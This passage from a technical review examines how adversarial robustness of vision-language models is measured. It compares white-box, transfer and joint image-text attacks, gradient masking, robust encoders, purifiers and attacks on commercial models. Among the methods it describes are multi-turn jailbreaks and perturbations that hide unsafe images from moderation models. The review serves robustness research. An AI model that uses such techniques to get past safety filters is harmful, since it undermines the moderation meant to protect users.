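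Wang and colleagues treat the result as a sensitivity check, not a full-scale estimate. The 44-point increase for Crescendo is an average over six targets, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with only 58% of its "full compliance" labels. The same judge scored both attackers, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact rates.

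The comparison with a source model is also imperfect. The attacker had up to ten turns and could respond to earlier ones, so these are query-based attacks, not transfer attacks. GPT-4o was also one of the six targets, so in the original set-up it sometimes attacked itself.

In the same study, changing the modality had much less effect than changing the attacker. For two of the strategies, Wang and colleagues compared text-only conversations with ones that switched between text and the other formats each target accepted. They wrote the attacker's words on a canvas to make images and used synthetic speech for audio. Switching formats didn't reliably increase success in any of the 24 comparisons, and for GPT-4o one strategy's rate fell by about 12 points. The study didn't test images with optimised pixels, so these results apply only to presenting the same words in a different format.

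### What an image-only score leaves out

A multimodal model is vulnerable if an attacker can make it fail through any input the attacker controls. A low success rate for image attacks therefore covers only part of the risk. Let $\mathrm{ASR}^*$ be the rate for the best possible attack on a given input, with the source, target and budgets fixed. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}^*_{\text{both}} \ge \max\big(\mathrm{ASR}^*_{\text{image}},\ \mathrm{ASR}^*_{\text{text}}\big)$$

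because an attacker who may change both inputs can always leave one alone. The image-only rate puts no upper limit on the joint rate. For TCL with ALBEF as the source, a tester who tried only PGD would report that attacks fail more than 96% of the time. With the same source and the same image budget, plus one changed word, the best joint attack succeeds on nearly two-thirds of the items.

A joint attack doesn't replace testing each input separately, because the inequality applies to the best possible attacks and actual methods can fall short of it. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a joint method called Co-Attack succeeded 23.6% of the time from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, while changing one word alone succeeded 29.3% of the time. The 2026 rerun got 29.6% for Co-Attack, so the shortfall may have come from the implementation.

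An image-only test can also put models in the wrong order. When the source is CLIP-CNN, the 2026 results for single-input attacks are:

| Target (source: CLIP-CNN) | Image only | One word only |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| TCL | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.7% | 27.1% |

CLIP-ViT looks like the most robust of the three models against image attacks but is clearly the least robust against text attacks. The same reversal appears on MSCOCO, where image attacks on CLIP-ViT succeed 5.6% of the time and text attacks succeed 52.3% of the time. A text-only test is also limited, because white-box attacks on CLIP-ViT succeed much more often on images than on text.

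The gap matters most for models with defences on one side only. *On Success and Simplicity* tested joint attacks on TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP with adversarially trained image encoders. SGA attacks crafted on ALBEF had success rates of 58.0% on TeCoA and 41.6% on FARE, compared with 32.4% on the ordinary CLIP-ViT. This doesn't prove that adversarial training made the models weaker, because the rates may include items the models got wrong without an attack. All the caption-finding rates for TeCoA and FARE are exact multiples of 0.1%, which suggests that they are shares of all 1,000 test images.

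## How do white-box results compare with transfer results?

A model can fail almost every white-box test but pass almost every transfer test. In one experiment, captions from a version of LLaVA with an adversarially trained encoder scored 118 without an attack. They scored 114 on images crafted on standard CLIP, 97 on images crafted on another adversarially trained encoder, and 19 in a white-box attack. The white-box score estimates how badly the model can fail, while the transfer scores estimate what an attacker could do with those two source models.

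### What each test estimates

Let $V(T)$ be the share of test items for which at least one permitted image makes the target $T$ fail:

$$V(T) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_T} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ within the budget satisfies } c(T(x'),y)\big]$$

Nobody can exactly compute a VLM's worst case, $V(T)$, because there are far too many permitted images to check. White-box and transfer rates are therefore both lower bounds on $V(T)$, as with the searches for image jailbreaks. The white-box rate is usually much closer to $V(T)$ because the attack uses the target's own gradients.

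An attacker who has the target's weights can also craft images on other models and try them on the target, so a good white-box attacker should never do worse than a transfer attacker. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 30% of items and a transfer attack succeeds on 40% of the same items, with the same budget and criterion. Then $V(T)$ is at least 40%, and the white-box attack missed failures on at least 10% of the items.

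Comparing individual items is a more sensitive check than comparing rates. If the white-box attack breaks 30 items out of 100 and the transfer attack breaks 20, the rates look normal. But if the white-box attack missed 12 of those 20, the two attacks together break 42 items, so $V(T)$ is at least 42%.

A low transfer rate gives little information about $V(T)$. It can still be useful to a developer who keeps a model's weights secret, provided that attackers have no model more similar to the target than the source models in the test. If the weights are public, anyone can run the white-box attack, so a low transfer rate offers no protection.

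### When gradients mislead the attack

A white-box attack can fail because the model is robust or because its gradients are useless for finding inputs that fool it. The second case is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that masking makes harmful perturbations harder to find but doesn't remove them.

A model that is extremely confident in its correct answers can mask its gradients by accident. Classifiers usually have the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score for that class is

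$$p - 1$$

If $p$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so the image never changes if the gradient is zero. If the gradient is tiny but not zero, rounding errors may determine its sign, and PGD then takes full-sized steps in meaningless directions.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes an image classifier on which a transfer attack was slightly more effective than a white-box attack. A one-step white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 left the classifier with 14.04% accuracy. The same attack crafted on a source model, trained separately with the same architecture, left it with 13.22%. On one image, only the transfer attack worked. The source model's gradient easily raised the target's loss, while the target's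 own gradient, computed at zero loss, gave no useful direction.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several warning signs of gradient masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). One is a black-box attack that beats the white-box attack. Another is a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, which suggests that the longer search got stuck. It is also a warning sign if random sampling finds failures that a gradient attack misses, or if an attack sometimes fails with no limit on how much it can change the image. Without a limit, the attack could replace the whole image, so it should always succeed.

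Attacks that don't use gradients are another way to check for gradient masking, since masking doesn't affect them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compared gradient attacks with SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs. On a classifier without masking, the gradient attacks should all do better than SPSA.

A model with gradient masking may still have some real robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* suggests that a defence with high accuracy under white-box attacks and fair accuracy under black-box attacks probably has both.

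Comparing white-box results with transfer results can expose a weak white-box attack. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) used this comparison, along with tests of step count and large budgets, to argue that its defence doesn't mask gradients. However, the comparison can't show that a white-box attack is strong, because even a mediocre one can easily beat a transfer attack if the source model is a poor match for the target.

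### How a stronger attack changes the white-box result

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured how much a white-box result on LLaVA depends on the attack. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different vision encoders and attacked each version through the whole model.

The encoders included standard CLIP and several adversarially trained models. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet photographs, with a constraint that keeps their embeddings close to CLIP's so that the encoders fit into existing VLMs. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on a much larger set of attacked web images and their captions. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had similar large-scale training, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet.

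The simpler attack was APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It ran for 100 steps in 16-bit arithmetic to push the model away from one correct caption or answer. The stronger attack, APGD-Ensemble, first ran APGD with several correct captions or answers. It then set aside the items on which the model's score had fallen below a threshold and attacked the rest again in 32-bit arithmetic.

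This "ensemble" combines attacks, not source models, which makes the name confusing. The source and target are the same model throughout, so these are white-box results.

The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each and a budget of 8/255. The caption score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions for the same image. Higher scores are better, and they can exceed 100.

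| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: no attack | APGD | APGD-Ensemble | Questions: no attack | APGD | APGD-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 12.48% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 25.92% | 14.19% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 30.26 | 11.18 | 46.37% | 21.77% | 13.12% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.89 | 54.72 | 32.93 | 44.58% | 25.76% | 21.28% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 64.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 32.53% | 25.92% |

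With standard CLIP, LLaVA still answered about one question in eight correctly under the simpler attack, and its accuracy was 26.34% on VQAv2, one of the four question datasets. Under the stronger attack, it got every question wrong on all four datasets, so it had kept some accuracy under the simpler attack only because that attack was weak.

The adversarially trained encoders also did worse under the stronger attack. FARE lost two-thirds of its remaining caption score, and AdvXLCLIP-L lost about a third. On question answering, FARE and AdvXL-H looked equally robust under APGD but were seven points apart under the stronger attack.

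The difference may be partly because a question often has several acceptable answers, so an attack that moves the model away from one can leave it giving another. Lu and colleagues' set-level attack addressed the same problem for captions. The 16-bit arithmetic may also have rounded some small gradients to zero, which would be a mild form of masking. Malik and colleagues changed both conditions in the stronger attack, so its results don't separate the two effects.

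A weak attack can also hide the benefit of a defence. Malik and colleagues found that training the projector and language backbone of the AdvXLCLIP-L version on attacked images raised its question-answering accuracy by 1.5 points under APGD but by 4.3 points under the stronger attack. The same training did not help LLaVA with standard CLIP, which still scored at or near zero under the stronger attack.

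Another test ran a targeted attack for 10,000 steps to make LLaVA produce one of three chosen captions. Each success rate comes from 75 attempts, with 25 photographs tested on all three captions. The attack almost always succeeded on the standard CLIP version. FARE partly resisted it at a budget of 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted it at both.

A white-box attacker can exploit whichever part of the model is weakest. Malik and colleagues tested a VLM with different image encoders on COCO captioning under APGD. It scored 8.36 with standard CLIP alone and 75.58 with the robust encoder AdvXL-G alone. With both encoders it scored 10.88, so adding the robust encoder helped little while the vulnerable one remained.

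Two other white-box methods gave results consistent with APGD's for the best model, which makes it less likely that the model's robustness is specific to one attack. Its score under attack is still only an upper limit on its worst-case score, because a better attack could lower the score further.

### Do standard sources make robust targets look too good?

Many transfer tests use images crafted on standard encoders, since these are the most widely available. To test whether standard encoders also work well as sources for attacking adversarially trained models, Malik and colleagues used four versions of LLaVA as both sources and targets. The table shows their COCO caption scores at 8/255, where lower scores mean more successful attacks.

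| Source | Target: CLIP | Target: FARE | Target: AdvXL-H | Target: AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.49 | 117.94 | 108.43 | 110.40 |
| CLIP | 1.95 (white-box) | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE | 44.90 | 19.13 (white-box) | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 (white-box) | 95.12 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 (white-box) |

Adversarial images made with standard CLIP transfer very poorly to the robust models. They lower FARE's score by about 4 points and the scores of the two AdvXL models by less than one. Images made with AdvXL-H lower FARE's score by 21 points. A tester who had only CLIP as a source would conclude that attacks barely affect FARE, but the white-box attack removes 99 of its 118 points.

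A robust source reduces this error but doesn't remove it. AdvXL-H, the most effective of the other three sources against FARE, causes only about a fifth of the white-box drop.

Beating transfer attacks doesn't prove that a white-box attack is strong. In a separate test, single APGD reduced FARE's score on these captions to 46.66, far below 96.62, the lowest score in any transfer test. APGD would therefore pass the comparison with transfer, but the stronger attack reduced the score to 19.13.

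Malik and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer well between the CLIP-based models, but their table supports this in only one direction. Attacks from FARE lower CLIP's score by 82 points, while attacks from CLIP hardly affect FARE. They also note that sharing the same language model across all four versions didn't help attacks transfer, which agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' results on image jailbreaks.

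The corresponding VQAv2 results are less reliable. LLaVA's accuracy with standard CLIP was 32.82% in the white-box test, although the stronger attack reduced it to zero in the main experiment. The versions were trained somewhat differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In another transfer test, the group attacked a source ensemble of five standard encoders (three vision transformers, a convolutional network and SigLIP). They raised the budget to 16/255 and asked the targets to describe 100 photographs. GPT-4 judged whether each description correctly identified the main object. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10 to 12 points more accurate than the nearest robust alternatives.

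That lead is only 10 to 12 photographs. The source ensemble also contained no adversarially trained encoder, so the test may have underestimated how vulnerable the robust targets are. Five sources are more varied than one, but they may all share the weakness that standard CLIP showed as a source.

#### A second matrix, with only the encoder changed

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found the same pattern in a more tightly controlled experiment. They changed only LLaVA's encoder, keeping its projector and language model fixed. They crafted adversarial images with 100 steps of PGD and tested them on 500 VQAv2 questions that every version had answered correctly before the attack. The table shows attack success rates at 4/255, which include no background errors.

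| Source | Target: CLIP | Target: FARE | Target: TeCoA | Target: Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% (white-box) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% (white-box) | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% (white-box) | 6.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% (white-box) |

When standard CLIP is the source model, attacks on FARE and Sim-CLIP fail on every question. When Sim-CLIP is the source, attacks on FARE succeed on 11.8% of the questions, close to the white-box rate.

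Transfer attacks also succeeded less often than white-box attacks on the group's image classifiers, even when the source and target had the same architecture. White-box attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded on 32.2% of images. Attacks transferred from a robust vision transformer succeeded on 7.4%, and those from a standard ResNet-50 succeeded on 0.4%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the pixels that affect standard models have little effect on robust ones. A robust model's gradients are close to zero for most pixels, and the larger values cluster around meaningful parts of the image. A perturbation crafted on a standard model therefore uses much of its budget on pixels that hardly matter to a robust target.

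In both studies, the robust targets looked much safer from image attacks when the source was a standard model than when it was a robust one. This may not hold for attacks that also change the text, because the joint attacks in *On Success and Simplicity* had high success rates on TeCoA and FARE even though their source, ALBEF, is a standard model.

#### Robust sources against standard targets

Attacks generated on robust models can transfer well to standard models, but the evidence depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In Wang and colleagues' classifier tests at a budget of 16/255, PGD attacks generated on a standard ResNet-50 succeeded on an average of 6.2% of images across three other standard classifiers. Attacks generated on a robust Swin-B, another type of vision transformer, succeeded on an average of 78.5% across four standard classifiers.

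The group doesn't take the higher rate as proof of a shared weakness, because a perturbation this large may damage the image's content, which would cause mistakes in almost any model. They therefore use 4/255 in their main tests. At that budget, attacks generated on the robust ResNet-50 succeeded against the standard ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images.

For VLMs, the two studies' results differ even at 4/255. Wang and colleagues found that attacks from FARE changed 2.2% of standard LLaVA's correct answers on VQAv2. In Malik and colleagues' matrix, attacks from FARE reduced accuracy on the same dataset from 75.66% to 59.30%, a drop of over a fifth. Malik and colleagues used a different attack and trained LLaVA separately with each encoder. Wang and colleagues also excluded every question that at least one of their four versions got wrong, which probably left easier questions.

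### Do robust models share weaknesses?

Based on their results, Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that adversarial training leaves models with similar remaining weaknesses, so an attacker who breaks one public model can use the same images against others with the same kind of defence.

They measure this by dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate:

$$\text{normalised rate} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}(S,T,a)}{\mathrm{ASR}(T,T,a)}$$

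The normalised rate accounts for robust targets being harder to attack from any source. It is 86% in one direction between FARE and Sim-CLIP and 91% in the other. It ranges from 43% to 51% between either of these models and TeCoA, and is below 5% from standard CLIP to the robust models.

The absolute rates are much less alarming than the normalised ones. Even with full access, the attack changes only about one answer in eight for the robust encoders. Most successful attacks on either FARE or Sim-CLIP also work on the other, but few attacks succeed in the first place. The normalised rate doesn't show this because it can be the same whether the white-box rate is 13% or 90%.

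#### Shared training or shared ancestry?

FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP are all fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so their similar weaknesses could come from their common starting point. Wang and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because attacks made on standard CLIP don't transfer to the robust versions, even though they were fine-tuned from it. But the three may have kept the same robust features from the original model, in which case both their starting point and their training would matter.

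The classifier tests help separate the two explanations because they use four architectures. Among adversarially trained classifiers at 4/255, transfer rates range from 1.4% to 13.6%, and normalised rates from about 10% to 32%. These are well below the rates between the CLIP descendants.

Malik and colleagues' matrix shows a similar pattern. FARE and the AdvXL encoders have different origins, and attacks from the AdvXL models cause about a fifth of the white-box drop in FARE's caption score. Attacks from FARE cause less than a tenth of the white-box drop in the AdvXL models' scores. Robust training therefore seems to give unrelated models some shared weaknesses, but the strongest transfer so far is between models that descend from the same encoder. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that attacks on language models transferred well between fine-tuned versions of a single model.

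Wang and colleagues also looked for shared weaknesses without running an attack. They reduced each model's gradient $G$ to a map that marks every colour value in the image as positive, negative or insensitive:

$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sgn}(G_i) & \text{if } |G_i| > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cosine similarity between two such maps was near zero when at least one classifier was standard, and positive when both were robust. Encoders in LLaVA showed the same pattern. This fits the theory of Demontis and colleagues that attacks transfer when gradients align. Earlier transfer studies lacked this kind of direct measurement on VLMs.

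However, the threshold $\tau$ was the same for every model, so a model with smaller gradients gets more zeros. Some of the difference between standard and robust models could therefore come from gradient size, although size alone wouldn't make the signs in two robust models agree.

#### The white-box rates may be too low

A normalised rate is only as reliable as the white-box rate it is divided by, and the white-box attack in this study looks weak. At 4/255, it changed 35.0% of standard LLaVA's correct VQAv2 answers. In Malik and colleagues' main experiment, even single APGD removed about 62% of that model's accuracy on the same dataset at the same budget. For FARE, the corresponding figures are 13.8% and about 39%. The studies chose their questions differently, but that may not explain such a large gap.

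Results at a larger budget give another reason for doubt. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the white-box success rate on standard CLIP increased only from 35.0% to 39.6%. Malik and colleagues reduced accuracy on this dataset to zero with a budget of 8/255. A success rate that levels off far below 100% as the budget grows resembles one of the warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe.

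At 16/255, two transfer rates also exceed the white-box rate. Attacks on Sim-CLIP succeed 33.2% of the time when crafted on Sim-CLIP itself, 33.4% when crafted on FARE and 34.8% when crafted on TeCoA. The gaps are small, at one and eight questions out of 500. But all three attacks used the same questions, so the white-box attack must have missed at least eight possible failures.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the encoders mask their gradients. The attack pushes LLaVA away from one reference answer, so, like single APGD, it may fail when other answers are also correct.

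If FARE's white-box rate were 39% and the transfer rate from Sim-CLIP stayed the same, the normalised rate would fall from 86% to about 30%. A stronger attack might also raise the transfer rate, so the true normalised rate is uncertain. The comparison between sources is more reliable than the normalised rate, because every source used the same attack and CLIP did far worse as a source than the robust models.

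### Defences that alter the image first

Some defences leave the model unchanged and alter the image before the model processes it. Testing such a defence with images crafted on the undefended model is a transfer test, even though the attacker has all of the model's weights, because the source is the model alone and the target is the model plus the defence.

Malik and colleagues tested a simple defence of this kind by adding random noise to every image before giving it to LLaVA with standard CLIP. The stronger attack had reduced the model's scores almost to zero without the noise. Adding noise raised them to levels comparable with those of the adversarially trained versions, and performance on ordinary images stayed about the same.

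The noise seems to work because adversarial features are less stable than ordinary ones. Adding enough noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. For the most robust model tested, the similarity was already about 0.95 and hardly changed.

The group then tested an attacker with some knowledge of the defence, who crafted images against the average loss over several noisy copies, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The defence still worked, but the group says the gains do not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, so they call the noise a practical black-box defence. The recovered scores were measured under these two attacks and don't establish the defended model's worst case.

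The group also retested a defence that changes the text prompt, for example by warning the model that the image may be adversarial. An earlier study had found that such prompts made ordinary VLMs more robust to single APGD, but the gains were marginal under the stronger attack.

Several newer defences correct images or embeddings while CLIP is running. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that test-time counterattack, an earlier method, gives limited robustness against a 100-step PGD attack. *ATAC* (2025) reports some robustness even against adaptive attacks. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) adjusts the strength of its correction according to how much more an image's features move under strong noise than under weak noise. It reports gains against several types of attack. For each of these methods, the white-box result that matters is against an attacker who knows about the correction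 and optimises through it.

#### Purifiers and the choice of source

Wang and colleagues' experiments with purifiers show how much such knowledge can matter. A purifier is meant to remove a perturbation from an image, for example by blurring or compressing the image, or by regenerating it with a diffusion model. The group put different purifiers in front of a standard ResNet-50 classifier, not a VLM. The table shows error rates at 4/255 for four of the eight purifiers. DiffPure, ContrastDiff and SSNI use diffusion models.

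| How the group crafted the attack | DiffPure | ContrastDiff | SSNI | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.8% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 10.6% |
| On the classifier alone | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 19.4% |
| Through a simple blurring filter | 7.4% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 35.8% |
| Through another diffusion purifier | 63.6% | 58.0% | 91.2% | 82.2% |

With the same classifier, targets and budget, DiffPure and ContrastDiff make hardly more errors than on unaltered images when the attack does not include a purifier, but they fail on around 60% of images when it includes a different diffusion purifier.

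These are still transfer rates because the attacker doesn't use the target's own purifier, but the attacker has the target's exact classifier. An attacker without that classifier might succeed less often.

Transfer attacks are particularly useful here because an ordinary white-box attack is often impractical. Gradients can't pass through JPEG compression directly, and computing them through a full diffusion purifier can take too much memory. A successful transfer attack avoids both problems and still gives a lower bound on $V(T)$.

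The result also depends on how many random runs of the purifier the attacker averages over at each step. Against DiffPure, the attack succeeded on 49.0% of images with one run per step, 63.6% with five, and 67.4% with ten. The rate was still rising at ten runs, so even 67.4% may be an underestimate.

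## What do transfer tests show about closed commercial models?

Only the developer of a closed model can use its gradients to attack it. Everyone else has to query the model or send it images crafted on other models, and the choice of those other models can greatly affect the success rate. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a wrong caption for 16.6% of attacked photographs, apparently with a single CLIP encoder as the source. When they crafted the images on three CLIP encoders and varied the inputs, the same attack succeeded 80.0% of the time.

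### Why the sources are public encoders

Testers need the source model's gradients, so they use models with public weights, usually CLIP encoders. Attacking an encoder is also faster than attacking a whole VLM. Zhang and colleagues measured about 10 seconds per image for GDA and 28 for Schlarmann and Hein's attack, which runs through all of BLIP-2. Zhang and colleagues also expect CLIP to be a fairly stable stand-in for other models because it was trained on a large and varied set of captioned images.

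Zhao and colleagues set the pattern for later transfer tests in 2023 by crafting targeted images on the public models CLIP and BLIP and trying them on five open VLMs, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that an attacker might want to fool, but didn't test it because OpenAI had not yet released its image input and they wanted other researchers to be able to repeat their tests. They warned that the success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the source and target models are.

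In the same year, Dong and colleagues attacked Google's commercial chatbot Bard, using an ensemble of public models as the source. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports that their success rate on image descriptions was 22%. The captioning tests on LLaVA used the same method, called Attack-Bard, and it still works on later models.

### What several sources and varied inputs add

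An attack on one encoder can exploit details that no other model shares. To avoid this, testers average the attack's loss over $M$ source models and $K$ random variations of the image, such as different crops and sizes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_m\big(A_k(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on source $m$ and $A_k$ is one of the variations. A perturbation that works on only one encoder, or only at one image size, improves the objective only slightly. The variations also help the perturbation keep working if a commercial service resizes or crops the image.

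In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 60.0% of the time on average with one CLIP source model, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. With three sources, using ten variations per step instead of three raised the rate from 71.7% to 81.4%. The fourth source may have added little because it was a second CLIP-B/32, trained on different data. A model less like the other three might have added more.

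The study also gives a theoretical reason to want an attack that works evenly across the sources. Suppose that the attack's score has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across all combinations of source and variation. If a new model behaves like a mixture of these combinations with different weights, its expected score is at least

$$\mu - \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$$

where $\kappa$ measures how far the new weights are from the original ones. With $\mu = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 1$, the guaranteed score is 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only 0.3 if $\sigma$ is 0.3. Nie and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee success on an arbitrary unseen model. The target has to resemble some mixture of the sources, and outsiders can't check that for a closed model.

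Source ensembles don't help every kind of attack. Image jailbreaks crafted on eight varied VLMs still failed on a ninth.

### GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4

Zhang and colleagues tested four untargeted attacks on commercial models. Each attack used three CLIP source models (L/14, B/16 and B/32) and varied inputs, apparently with the study's usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They used a judge model to check whether each caption still fitted the original photograph.

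| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-Bard | 45.7% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| Cui and colleagues | 52.0% | 45.6% | 59.0% |
| VT-Attack | 64.3% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| GDA | 80.0% | 66.8% | 81.7% |

All eight attack success rates on the two GPT models correspond to whole numbers of images out of 300, so each could be off by about 5 points by chance. GPT-5.4 resists the attacks no better than the much older GPT-4o, except under VT-Attack, where it is better by a fraction of a point.

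These rates aren't comparable with the study's rates on open models because the attacks were set up differently. GDA succeeded 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 55.4% on LLaVA, but the attack on LLaVA used only one source model and no varied inputs. Zhang and colleagues used the stronger set-up for the commercial models because direct transfer worked less well on them, and they report no results from it for the open models.

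Another of their experiments, a test of defences, allows a fairer comparison. GDA's success rates without defences on the open models are almost identical to the single-source results, so this test presumably used one source throughout. Its rates are 16.6% on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, well below the 33.2% on Kimi-VL, the lowest of the six open models. The commercial models therefore look harder to attack than the open ones when the conditions match.

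The same experiment limits how much of the 80.0% could be ordinary captioning mistakes. After JPEG compression of the attacked images, the judge rejected only 8.4% of GPT-4o's captions and 8.8% of Gemini's. If neither the attack nor the compression improves captions, the models' ordinary error rates can't be higher than that, so the attack must have caused most of the failures in the three-source test.

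In a smaller test in the study, GPT-4.1 had to sort 100 chest X-rays into four diagnoses. GDA had a success rate of 61%, counting any wrong diagnosis as a success. The study doesn't give GPT-4.1's error rate on the unaltered X-rays, and random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the 61% doesn't show how many of the errors the attack caused.

### Three sources against ten commercial models

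Nie and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using their targeted attack, O-Attack. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with a second photograph, the goal image, and tried to make the target model describe the first as if it were the second. They crafted the attack images on three CLIP encoders (B/16, B/32 and the larger G/14) with a budget of 16/255, and queried the target models only to evaluate the finished images.

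The target model described both the altered photograph and the goal image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a successful attack. COA, an older attack, succeeded only 0.6% of the time on average, so the rate of chance matches can hardly be higher than that.

M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two earlier methods, use the same three source models as O-Attack. The table shows their results on some of the 24 models in the study.

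| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 37.6% | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 62.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 12.6% | 16.3% | 49.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 73.9% | 77.6% | 95.5% |

(The study labels the Grok model 4.3 in its main results but 4.1 in its list of models.)

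Across the study's ten "frontier commercial models", the average attack success rate was 36.2% for M-Attack, 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 77.1% for O-Attack. Not all ten are closed. According to the study, four of them, including MiMo V2.5, have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power could attack those four directly.

The sources and budget are the same in all three columns, so the differences come from the attack method. Success rates on the four closed models at the top of the table are 31 to 45 points below LLaVA's under M-Attack, but only 10 to 18 points below under O-Attack. Much of the closed models' apparent advantage therefore came from a weaker attack, although the gap also narrows because success rates cannot exceed 100%. The order of the targets changes too. GPT-5.4 looks slightly more robust than MiMo V2.5 under M-Attack and clearly less robust under O-Attack.

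The perturbation budget can also change which model is more vulnerable. With M-Attack at 8/255, the attack success rate was 16% on GPT-5.4 and 4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at 16/255 the rate was higher on Claude. O-Attack's average across six models rose from 47.7% at 8/255 to 81.4% at 16/255. The per-model rates at 8/255 are all whole numbers, which suggests that they come from only 100 images per model.

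#### The threshold for success

A similarity above 0.5 is a fairly loose criterion, because the instructions to the rating model define 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. For example, one attack tried to make a motorboat look like sheep in a grassy field. Claude described three sheep, but they were looking out of the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top, not in a field.

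Raising the threshold sharply lowers success rates. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9, which requires a description almost identical to the attacker's goal. M-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 is then 0.3%, compared with 29.1% at 0.5 in Nie and colleagues' test. At 0.9, the paper's own attack ranges from about 3% on GPT-5.2 to 15% on Claude Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode. These rates are low because few descriptions matched the attacker's goal in nearly every detail. The models may still have described the original photographs incorrectly.

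The attack success rate also depends on how the question is worded. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL with an untargeted attack. The average success rate was 66.0% when the question named the correct object and asked whether the image showed it, and 75.0% when the model had to name the main object itself. Claude 3.5 judged the answers to the second question, including its own.

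#### Other tasks

Nie and colleagues also tested whether O-Attack can hide unsafe content from a model that moderates images. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. If the images each model had originally missed stayed undetected, the attack hid about 88% of the images GPT-5.5 had detected and 98% of those Claude Opus 4.8 had detected.

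Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably protect it. O-Attack's success rate on captioning with GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. The study says reasoning can even amplify the attack, but the six-point rise could easily be chance if the test used 100 images, as the whole-number rates suggest.

### Are newer models harder to attack?

M-Attack's developers claimed a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for the same method on GPT-5.4, though the two tests may have counted success differently. O-Attack reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4 with the same three source models, so most of the weakness remained, and M-Attack's lower rate is not good evidence that OpenAI had made its models much more robust.

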